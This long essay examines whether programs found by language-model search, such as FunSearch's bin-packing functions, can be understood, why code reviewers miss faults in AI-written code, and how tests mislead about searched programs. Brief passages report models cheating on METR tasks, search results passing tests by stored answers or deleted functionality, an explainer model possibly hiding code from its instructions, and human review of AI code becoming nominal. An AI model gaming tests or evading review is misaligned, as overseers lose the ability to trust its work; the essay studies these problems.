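For c12's problems they used FirstFit in the middle step, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24. Over 1,000 test problems, this used 0.71% fewer bins on average than c12 and 2.71% fewer than BestFit. For c14's problems they used WorstFit with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, which beat c14 by 0.12%, the Evolution of Heuristics function by 0.15% and BestFit by 3.39%. They chose the thresholds separately for each kind of problem by trying many pairs, so the 0.12% lead over c14 doesn't mean much. The more important result is that adjusting two thresholds was enough to match c14. All their experiments ran in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed about a million samples from its language model.

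The two thresholds also have an obvious meaning, so people can adjust them when the items change. The searched functions are harder to adapt, and they do worse on other distributions of item sizes, as Sim, Renau and Hart had already found in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). Like the searched functions, the simple rule can leave many bins partly empty when there are only a few items.

The same idea is hidden in a function that looks nothing like a rule with thresholds. The FunSearch supplement includes a simpler alternative to c12, which performs slightly worse but still beats BestFit. It multiplies the room in a bin by 1.56, subtracts the item's size, subtracts four times the natural logarithm of the room and adds 0.16. If the result is larger than the item's size, it substitutes 0.56 times the item's size. Then it flips the sign. Working through the arithmetic for three sizes of item shows what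 this does:

| Item size | Fills the tightest bin if it would leave | Refuses to leave | Otherwise takes the first bin where it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 or less | 9 to 14 | 15 or more |
| 40 | 9 or less | 10 to 21 | 22 or more |
| 60 | 10 or less | 11 to 28 | 29 or more |

So this function also has a lower and an upper threshold, and both rise with the size of the item. They are easy to find if you know to look for them, but a reader is unlikely to guess them from the numbers 1.56 and 0.16.

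### Reading a program and predicting it

Herrmann and Pallez use a definition proposed by Been Kim and colleagues in 2016, under which a method is interpretable if its user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. This is much more demanding than readability. Anyone who knows some Python can read c14, and with a calculator they can correctly predict its choice for a particular item, as in the example above. But the prediction isn't efficient, because they have to do a calculation for every bin that has room, and at the end they have no better idea of what will happen to the next item.

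c12 does much better on this definition. After working through a few cases, a reader can say where an item will go almost at a glance.

Herrmann and Pallez then replace the definition with a harder test: whether someone could have told from the code that the function would beat BestFit. They conclude that no one could have done so for c14 or the Evolution of Heuristics function. This test seems too strict. BestFit is easy to follow, yet mathematicians were still working out its average performance in the 1980s, and one paper on the subject, by Bentley and colleagues, had "unexpected" in its title. As with the heating controller, someone can predict each decision a packing rule makes without knowing its long-run results. People who want to rely on a program may need to predict only its individual decisions.

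Herrmann and Pallez also criticize the functions because nobody has reused the ideas in them. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the functions. This is weak evidence. They argue in the same article that researchers hadn't studied these particular packing problems because they didn't think the problems were important, which would also help explain why few people wanted to reuse the solutions.

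Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a more general reason to separate readability from understanding. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person could take the input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term. It requires that a person can inspect the whole model at once, so it limits the depth of its decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Lipton argues that a model's type doesn't guarantee that it is simulatable. A very long list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

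Duede and Davey's description of neural networks, as things that people can inspect but not survey, therefore applies to long programs as well.

Lipton adds that a large model can need little computation to produce one answer. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints needs only about twenty tests to reach any one of them. Someone could check a single decision in a few minutes without understanding the tree as a whole. Such a check is useful for investigating a decision that has already gone wrong, but it doesn't help much with predicting the next decision.

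### Short programs with many weights

Short programs can be hard to understand too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes a system called ProRL that writes programs for deciding which factory job a machine should do next. The paper's example is only a few lines long and uses two conditions to choose among three standard rules, such as doing the job with the most work remaining. Each condition is a weighted sum of five measurements plus a constant, which makes twelve numbers in all. The share of machines that are free, for instance, has a weight of −0.84 in the condition for the "most work remaining" rule and +1.66 in the condition for the "fewest operations remaining" rule, so having more machines free makes the program less likely to choose the first rule and more likely to choose the second.

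That is a real piece of understanding, and it would be harder to get from a neural network. But it holds only while the other four measurements stay the same. In a factory they probably won't, since the number of free machines and the number of jobs ready to start tend to change together. Lipton makes a similar point about weights in general. A model might link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also accounts for age and illness.

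ProRL limits its programs to a depth of four levels because large programs are hard for people to understand, even though deeper programs can perform better.

Another response is to write rules for only part of the job. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, note that rules for every small movement of a game character quickly become too complicated to read. In the most transparent version of their system, NEXUS, readable rules choose which skill to use, such as surfacing when a submarine is low on oxygen, and neural networks carry it out. Only one rule can apply at a time, so people can trace each choice of skill to a single rule. They can tell why the submarine is surfacing, but not how the network will steer it past a shark on the way up.

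### Fifty thousand lines about chess

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, built something close to the chess program that one of Skalse's commenters proposed. A language model writes small functions, and decision trees, rather than a neural network, combine them. The trees need these functions because the contents of a single square are almost no help in predicting the winner, and a tree that didn't test all 64 squares might miss a queen. With a function that adds up the value of each side's pieces, even a very small tree can predict the winner better than chance.

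Poesia and Sampaio use two methods to get more features from the language model. In one, they train a set of trees on the existing features, measure how much each feature contributes, and show the language model some of the features and their scores when asking for new ones. In the other, they find the group of positions that the tree currently evaluates least accurately and ask the language model for a feature that would separate them. The results are often competitive with neural networks. A single chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code.

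They describe the features as highly intuitive, which is easy to believe of any one function. The whole model is much harder to understand. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 140 hours to read the code once, would miss some bugs, and would still have to work out how the trees combine hundreds of features. Because the model is simulatable only in its parts, whether it is interpretable depends on whether the question is about a single function, such as the one that counts pawns, or about which move the program will choose.

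### Having one model explain the program and another rebuild it

Few researchers have tested whether people understand programmatic policies, partly because the participants would have to know both programming and the task. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose a cheap substitute, which they call the LINT score. It works in four steps:

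1. A language model reads the program and explains it in ordinary language. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line description, though it may include numbers.
2. Another copy of the model checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer has to try again.
3. A further copy, which sees the explanation but not the program, tries to write the program from it. It gets five attempts.
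4. The researchers run each attempt and compare its behaviour with the original's. The best of the five counts.

A program scores high if an explanation of it in plain words contains enough information to reproduce its behaviour. This is sensible, because anyone who understands a program should be able to tell someone else what it does.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs they had reason to think were hard to read. For ten standard tasks, such as sorting and calculating a square root, GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary version and none of the prize-winning versions from a contest for unreadable code. They then took twenty policies for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, and padded them with useless lines that didn't change their behaviour. The rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original in about 94% of game situations with no padding, 87% with ten useless lines and 73% with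 23. For ten policies by human programmers, the figures fell from 98% to 92% and then 85% as the padding grew.

A different policy picked at random from the same twenty also agreed with the original 73% of the time, because much of the game consists of workers collecting resources. So with 23 useless lines, the explanation did no better on this measure than a randomly chosen policy. c12 has ten useless lines of its own, though nobody added them to confuse readers.

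Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures what a language model can understand. A model may know far more about strategy games than the person who has to use the policy, so the score can overstate how well that person would understand the program. It can also be too low if the program is in a language the model hasn't seen. The researchers regard studies with human readers as the proper standard but didn't run one. They also advise against using the score as a target for program search, since the explainer might then learn to ignore its instructions and hide the code in the explanation.

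c14 shows another problem. Its formula is short enough to dictate in plain words: "square the difference between this bin's room and the largest room, divide by the size of the item", and so on. A second model could rebuild the function perfectly from that, and neither model would need to notice the threshold of 21. The ban on line-by-line description is meant to prevent this, but it's hard to describe c14 in any other way until someone has done the experiments. The score also takes the best of five attempts, as judged against the original. A person who has only an explanation doesn't get to find out which of five interpretations was right.

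### What people did learn from reading

Reading c14 helped Herrmann and Pallez analyse it, although they write that their analysis was no different from what a complete black box would have required. By their own account, they worked out from the text that c14 would fill a bin completely whenever it could. They also saw that the subtraction would favour nearly empty bins that come after nearly full ones. This prompted them to compare c14 with WorstFit in the experiments that gave them the threshold.

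Herrmann and Pallez could read the function one line at a time, and found that its meaning became unclear only at the last line. They could also delete ten lines of c12 and confirm that nothing changed. Researchers can switch off parts of a neural network too, but a weight has no name and rarely does one job, so it is harder to say what they have removed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that ordinary code is easier to install than a network that needs special hardware. Herrmann and Pallez concede that their study resembles the process the FunSearch team had in mind, where the search proposes a program and people examine it for ideas. They also admit that knowing from FunSearch that something could beat BestFit may have helped them.

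The FunSearch team's best example of learning from code comes from its mathematical work. The output of the function used to build the cap set of 512 partly depends on whether digits at matching positions from the two ends of a list are the same. The researchers noticed this, simplified the program by hand and found an explicit description of the set.

Reading the code helped the researchers even more on a related problem, finding *admissible sets*, which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a function that builds an admissible set from lists of twelve digits. When the researchers read the function, they saw that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. They then checked the finished set and found that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. They restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which made the search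 space much smaller, and it found larger sets. The original function had raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

This meets even Herrmann and Pallez's strict standard for an interesting idea, since people could state it without the code and use it to design a better method. The program was easier to understand than c14 because its output was a finished set, so the researchers could check their reading of the code directly, and because a symmetry either holds or doesn't. Herrmann and Pallez had only c14's behaviour on the items they tried, and the rule they drew from it still mispredicts some of c14's choices.

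## How do faults escape people who read long programs?

Herrmann and Pallez had only a few lines of code to explain and could spend as long as they liked on experiments. Most people who read code at work have more of it and less time, and they are reading to find mistakes. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a *pull request*, and colleagues read it before it becomes part of the program, which is called *code review*. Reviewers catch many faults, but some get past several careful readers, and a few have lasted for years in publicly available code.

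### Two short faults in public code

In February 2014 Apple repaired the code that its phones and computers used to check the identity of secure websites. The fault was a single extra line. With shorter names, the code looked like this:

```c
if ((err = update(&hash, &params)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = final(&hash, &result)) != 0)
    goto fail;
```

The variable `err` stays at zero until a step fails. `goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which returns the value of `err`, and the rest of the program treats zero as a pass. The first `goto fail` runs only if the step above it failed. The second is indented as if it depended on the same condition, but it runs even when that step succeeds, because in the C language an `if` without braces controls only the statement right after it. The function then skips the remaining steps, including the check of the website's signature,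 and returns zero. On some kinds of connection, an attacker on the same wireless network could pose as someone's bank.

The extra line is ten characters long. It was on iPhones for about 17 months, starting with iOS 6 in September 2012. Apple also publishes the source code of this library for the Mac, and the version from autumn 2013 contains the line, so for about four months outsiders could have found the fault by reading the code.

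Heartbleed, which became public six weeks later, was a fault in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used for encryption. One computer can send another a short "heartbeat" message to check that the connection still works, and the second computer sends the same text back. Each message includes the length of its text. OpenSSL copied that many characters into its reply without checking that the message contained that many. Someone could send one character, give its length as 65,535, and get back that character followed by tens of thousands of others that came next in the other computer's memory. These sometimes included passwords and secret keys.

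The essential repair was one check that discards a message if its stated length is too large. The published standard for heartbeats already required this, so the programmers had a specification. The fault entered OpenSSL's public code on the last day of 2011 and stayed until April 2014. A second programmer had reviewed the change and also missed the fault.

### Faults that are hard to see

People who read a program usually follow an ordinary run of it in their heads, so they tend to miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, provides recent examples. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The translation caused 19 known *regressions*, which are faults in things that worked before.

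One of them involved an *assertion*, a statement that something must be true at a certain point in the program. The assertion in Bun's Zig code also added a file to a list. Zig runs that code in every version of the program. The matching Rust line looks almost the same, but Rust drops it from the version that users get. In that version the file was never added to the list, and automatic page updates broke for some projects. Developers who ran the debugging version saw nothing wrong.

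Other faults occur only in edge cases. The heating controller behaves oddly at exactly 19.63 degrees because of rounding. Bun had another such fault in its code for reading text in a format that uses bytes in pairs. If the text had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last one and the new version crashed. To find this by reading the code, someone would have to think of trying an odd number of bytes.

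Parts of a program can also be correct individually but fail when combined. Bun's display code replaces markers such as `<r>` with colour codes. The old version did this before it inserted a package's name, and the new version did it afterwards. The name is a clickable link, and the code that ends a link includes a backslash. In the new version, that backslash came directly before a marker and prevented it from being replaced correctly, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. Someone who read either piece of code alone would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

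Another regression combined an old mistake with a new one. Bun keeps a list of file names, and the Zig code had an off-by-one error that occurred when the list was full, at about 8.4 million names. The Rust code kept this error but used blocks of 64 entries instead of 2,048, so the list filled up at 270,272 names. Real projects reach that size, and Bun crashed.

A comment beside the number 64 accurately described it as a stand-in until a later stage of the work, but the stand-in stayed. Comments and layout can also be wrong. The indentation in Apple's code suggested a condition that didn't exist, and the comment about penalizing large bins in the Evolution of Heuristics function described the opposite of what the code did. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension”*, found that comments tend to appear in code that is large, complex and hard to read. Sumner similarly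 noticed suspiciously long comments defending workarounds in Claude's work, and had the reviewing copies of Claude reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. A long comment may be more useful as a sign of where to read carefully than as a description of the code.

Missing code is probably the hardest fault to see, because someone reading a program line by line examines the lines that are there. Heartbleed was caused by a missing check, and to notice a fault like that, a reader has to know already which checks the code needs. People can also plant any of these kinds of fault on purpose, and a reviewer who would miss an accidental fault has no reason to expect to catch the same fault when it is planted.

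### How many faults reviewers find

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, measured how often reviewers notice a missing check. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had worked as software developers for at least three years. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security.

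Eighty of them received a version open to *SQL injection*. The program put whatever a user typed straight into a database command, so a user could type something that altered the command. The other 66 received a version that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

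| Fault | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The two faults have the same root cause and similar fixes. But SQL injection is a standard textbook example, and many of the people who found it said it was common and easy to notice. The unchecked quantity doesn't resemble a well-known mistake, so a reviewer has to imagine someone entering a negative number. Reviewers' success evidently depends a lot on the kind of fault, even when the code is the same length.

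The warning helped a minority of the people who had missed the unchecked quantity, which suggests that they knew enough to find it but hadn't been looking for it. Braz and colleagues had also put an ordinary boundary mistake into the code to check that participants were taking the task seriously, and 76 of the 146 found it. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had thought the boundary mistake was the vulnerability. Finding one fault may have led them to stop looking for another.

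People who frequently reviewed code did better, as did people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Neither years of professional experience nor time spent on the review made a significant difference.

These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. The participants were volunteers who didn't know the program and had nothing to lose by missing a fault. Employees know their own program better, but they may have a dozen other changes waiting for review. Studies of real projects also disagree. Braz and colleagues mention a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that review reduces security bugs, and a study of the Chromium browser, which contradicts the idea that more reviews and reviewers make software more secure.

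### Longer changes and faster reading

A reader can more or less keep a 140-line change in mind. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* tested longer ones. Its 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones that contained planted faults, and their reviews of the small change were significantly more effective. People with a larger working memory were moderately better at finding faults that, like Bun's misprinted package name, a reader can see only by combining distant parts of the code. Working memory made almost no difference for other faults.

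Dividing a long change into smaller parts may not help reviewers find more faults. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes an experiment in which 28 developers reviewed either one large change or the same change in coherent parts. Those who had the parts reported fewer false alarms but didn't find more faults. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But dividing a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and a fault that depends on two distant pieces may be split between two reviews.

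Complexity also makes reviewers less cautious. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed code revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Length may explain some results like this one, because Chin and Holmes found that the number of lines of code correlates strongly with earlier measures of how hard the code is to understand.

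The evidence on reading speed is older and weaker. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, published figures from about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When people read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases. But nobody knew how many faults the code contained, and people may read a change quickly because it is simple and has few faults.

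In *The Math Doesn't Work*, a blog post about his own habits as a reviewer, Herrington reports spending fifteen minutes on two hundred lines and twenty minutes on a thousand, which is 800 lines an hour for the short change and 3,000 for the long one. He doesn't explain where the figures come from, but he describes the temptation to trust long code well: "The code that exceeded my working memory got my trust."

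### A million lines in eleven days

Before the translation, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, and he merged it after 11 days. The table shows how long one person would need to read it all.

| Reading speed | Hours | Forty-hour weeks |
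|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour (just below the Cisco threshold) | 2,523 | 63 |
| 800 lines an hour (Herrington, short changes) | 1,262 | 32 |
| 3,000 lines an hour (Herrington, long changes) | 336 | 8 |

At the slowest of these speeds, a minute of Claude's fastest writing takes more than three hours to read. Few people can read code carefully for forty hours a week, and at four hours a day the first row would rise to about two and a half years. Someone checking a translation also has to read the original, which is easier if they already know it well.

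Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. Careful reading at 400 lines an hour would therefore take roughly 40% as much labour as writing the program without the model. That is still a saving, but a far smaller one than a reader might expect from the figure of 11 days.

Sumner didn't read all the Rust code, and doesn't claim to have. He read a lot of it side by side with the Zig and checked that the copies of Claude he had assigned as reviewers were catching discrepancies. He also relied on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. A person comparing the two versions by eye is likely to pass over lines that match, and Sumner writes that most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

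The new version seems to have worked well. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 faults in the last Zig release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account isn't independent. Willison (2026) checked one part of it on his own computer and found that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release.

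Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a low rate, about one for every 53,000, but it includes only those that people had found when Sumner wrote. That was less than eight weeks after he merged the change, and Heartbleed lasted more than two years. Carefully reading a sample of the code would give a better estimate of how many faults remain, though it would miss many of the kinds that reviewers usually miss.

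### When changes arrive faster than reviewers can read

Few companies rewrite a whole program in 11 days, but ordinary changes can also come too quickly for reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

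The company reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered most of the difference, going from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

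The median pull request was still only 61 lines long, less than half the length of the change that Braz and colleagues used, so the main difficulty at this company wasn't that each change was too long to understand. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment. The researchers also looked for signs that quality had suffered and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. They caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A fault like Heartbleed wouldn't affect either measure until somebody found it.

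People seem to read code even less often on GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is developed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests within the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. The human reviewers were often instructing an agent rather than judging the code themselves.

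Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, warns that review can become nominal, meaning a person formally approves each change but has too little time or support to control anything. That person can still take the blame when something goes wrong.

### Whether reviewers distrust model-written code

Reviewers could make up for some of this by reading a model's code more sceptically, and many say they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they start with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 19% would block a human's change and 44% an AI's.

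People's survey answers may differ from what they do. In the experiment with 385 participants, some saw the proposed revision labelled as a human's work and others saw it labelled as an AI's. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, although complexity did. Earlier experiments that Rahman and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, but the machine was a repair tool from before language models. In another, 28 participants had to check and repair code from a language model, and those who knew where it came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects.

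Records of real reviews are mixed too. At the company with the doubled target, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or closure. They went through no more rounds of review, however, whereas *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds. Reviewers seem to treat such code somewhat differently when they read it, but these findings don't cover the growing share that they never read.

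People can also trust a model too much, especially when it is helping them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more confident that it was secure. If they had then reviewed their own code, their confidence would have been a poor guide to where the faults were.

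Suspicion helps reviewers most when they know which faults to look for. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java by human programmers and three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive. It had more unused parts, like the ten idle lines in c12, and more leftover debugging values, both of which a careful reader can spot. It also had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code was more complex and harder to maintain. Newer models may make different mistakes, but these results suggest that reviewers who focus on complicated passages could easily overlook a missing check in a simple one.

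## What do passed tests show about a program found by search?

Testing a program doesn't require an alert reviewer or anyone who understands the code. A computer can run the program on thousands of inputs overnight and compare every result with the right answer. How much passing the tests shows about the program depends on where the tests came from and on how people came to be testing this particular program, which is easier to overlook.

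### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a programmer writes a heating controller and tests it in 3,000 situations picked at random from those that will arise in use. It makes the right decision every time, but it may still fail in situations her sample missed. Let *p* be the controller's failure rate, the share of all situations in which it makes a wrong decision. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

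By the usual convention, she can rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, she can claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most about 1 in 1,000 situations.

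The controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean one or two wrong decisions a day. She would need three million tests to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

The rule rests on two assumptions. The first is that the tests resemble real use. If all her situations came from winter evenings, she has learned nothing about July afternoons, and 3,000 readings from consecutive minutes of one night would hardly count as independent. The second is that nobody picked the controller because it passed these tests. That is true if she wrote a single controller and then drew the situations, but not if the controller came from a program search, which keeps programs because they do well on its tests.

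### A million candidates

Suppose a search tries a million programs and keeps every one that passes all the tests. A share *q* of the candidates are right, and these always pass. Each wrong candidate passes with probability *r*. A wrong program that passes every test is a *false pass*. Among the survivors, the share of false passes is

(1 − q)r / (q + (1 − q)r)

The top line is the share of all candidates that are wrong but pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass at all. If one candidate in 10,000 is right, the result depends heavily on how strict the tests are:

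| | Tests that let through 1 wrong program in 1,000 | Tests that let through 1 wrong program in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs that pass | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | About 1,000 | About 1 |
| Wrong share of the survivors | 91% | 1% |

Tests that stop 999 wrong programs out of 1,000 sound strict, but this search produced 999,900 wrong programs.

More tests help. If every wrong candidate fails on one input in 1,000, about 6,900 independent tests will let through only one wrong program in 1,000, and twice as many will let through only one in a million. With the 3,000 tests from the earlier example, about 50,000 wrong candidates would pass alongside the 100 right ones, so 99.8% of the programs that passed every test, as the programmer's controller did, would be wrong.

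The number of candidates cancels out of the formula. If the programmer took a single draft from the same generator and it passed the tests in the table's first column, it would also have a 91% chance of being wrong. But only about one draft in 900 would pass, so she would usually see a failure and learn that the generator was poor. A search discards the failures, so someone who sees only the winner doesn't learn this. The rejected candidates are part of the evidence about the winner, but only its provenance includes them.

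The generator's quality matters here, as it did with the reviewer who catches 60% of faults. If half the drafts were right, only one in every 1,000 programs that passed the same tests would be wrong.

The formula counts a program that fails on one input in 1,000 as wrong, but some users could accept such a program. They would want to know how high the failure rate of a program that passed every test could be. A program with a failure rate of *p* passes *n* tests with probability at most e^(−pn). Among a million candidates, the chance that any program with at least that failure rate passes is at most a million times as large. Setting this bound to 5% gives p ≈ 17/n, which is about 1 in 180 for 3,000 tests. Searching through a million candidates therefore raises the limit on the failure rate by a factor of less than six, compared with testing a single program.

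But this calculation is valid only if the tests had no influence on the candidates. When a language model revises programs in a loop, the tests partly shape the later candidates. In the extreme case, a program could contain only a stored answer for each test, and it would pass however many tests there were. Measurements of the models themselves have a similar weakness. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of how long a task a model could complete depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

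### Why the winner's score is too good

Many searches rank programs by a score instead of passing or failing them, and scores usually depend partly on luck. This causes the *winner's curse*, a term from the study of auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated it most.

Suppose a search compares the energy bills of four hundred versions of the heating controller, all of which would really cost £100 a month to run. Each version is tested on its own month of random simulated weather, which typically moves the bill up or down by £5. The best of the four hundred will then score about £85 because its simulated weather was mild, but it will still cost £100 a month in a real house.

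Usually some versions really are better. If the true costs also differ by a typical £5, and both the costs and the luck follow a bell curve, the winner will score about £79 but actually cost about £89.50. The search has saved about £10 a month, half the apparent saving. Testing every version on the same weather would make the comparison fairer, but the winner might be the version that best suits that particular weather.

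Choosing the highest-scoring program inflates its reported result when scores depend partly on chance. Developers can easily correct for this by running the chosen program again under new random conditions and reporting only the second score. Ahmed and colleagues reported the best Atari controller from each run, so the same correction applies to their results wherever chance affected the scores.

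### Patches that passed

Researchers found many false passes in *automated program repair* years before language models could write patches. A repair system starts with a program that has a known bug and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It makes small edits to the code and runs the tests after each one. If all the tests pass, it proposes the edit as a *patch*.

The developers of one such system, GenProg, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105. (It turned out that 36 of the "bugs" were deliberate changes to the programs, but 2 out of 69 isn't much better.)

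Part of the problem was that some test scripts checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches produced the right output even on the tests they had supposedly passed.

Most of the patches that did pass the tests did not correctly fix the program. Of the 110, 104 only removed something the program could do, either by deleting code or by making the program stop early. For example, if a program crashes when it reads a certain sort of image, deleting the code that reads those images will stop the crash, and every test will pass unless one of them checks that the image appears. Some patches also opened new security holes.

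Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, whereas GenProg managed 18 and 2. When they reran GenProg on the bugs where it had produced a wrong patch, using corrected scripts and additional tests that exposed the earlier mistakes, it found no patches. The better tests eliminated the false passes, but the search still couldn't reach a correct patch. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a candidate got no credit for being nearly right, and GenProg had little to guide it.

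The readability of these patches had been misleading. An earlier study found that developers could maintain some of them as accurately as human-written patches and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest this is less surprising given that most of the patches just delete something. They found no indication of whether any of the developers had noticed that the patches were wrong.

Two of the same researchers went on to count false passes. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, gave two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, 12 hours to search for patches to each bug. One of the programs, the interpreter for the language PHP, has 8,471 tests, while none of the others has more than 773. These are the results for one configuration of SPR:

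| | Bugs with a passing patch | Passing patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 12 | 330 | 13 |
| The other programs | 9 | 10,823 | 6 |

For PHP, about one in 25 passing patches was correct, compared with about one in 1,800 for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's larger set of tests. PHP is only one program and may differ in other ways, but their explanation matches what the survivor formula would predict.

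Searching more widely often made the results worse. In one configuration that excluded PHP, Prophet's search space contained correct patches for 6 bugs, and the first passing patch it found was correct for 5 of them. In the largest configuration, the search space contained correct patches for 11 bugs, but the first passing patch was correct for only 2. Prophet had more candidates to test in the same 12 hours, and more incorrect patches could pass the tests before it reached a correct one.

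In the standard configuration, Prophet found a correct patch first for 15 of the 19 bugs that had one in the search space, compared with 11 for SPR. Prophet had learned from past human repairs what a correct patch tends to look like, and it tried the most promising candidates first. Language models have learned from far more human code, so a much larger share of their candidates are probably right. Their wrong candidates may also be closer to right than random edits are, and so more likely to pass the tests.

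### Packing rules on unfamiliar problems

FunSearch evolved the packing function c12 on 20 problems and c14 on 5, according to Herrmann and Pallez. Both functions beat BestFit on new problems, so they hadn't just fitted the few they were evolved on. But the item sizes in the new problems came from the same distributions as those in the original problems.

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart tested five evolved rules and five standard ones on 6,064 problems from twelve collections, with many different bin capacities and mixtures of items. They measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. For c14 and BestFit the averages were:

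| Problems | c14 | BestFit |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in its search, 1,000 items | 3.66% | 4.63% |
| Same distribution, 5,000 items | 0.69% | 4.14% |
| Same distribution, 10,000 items | 0.37% | 4.00% |
| The twelve collections | 113.21% | 5.85% |

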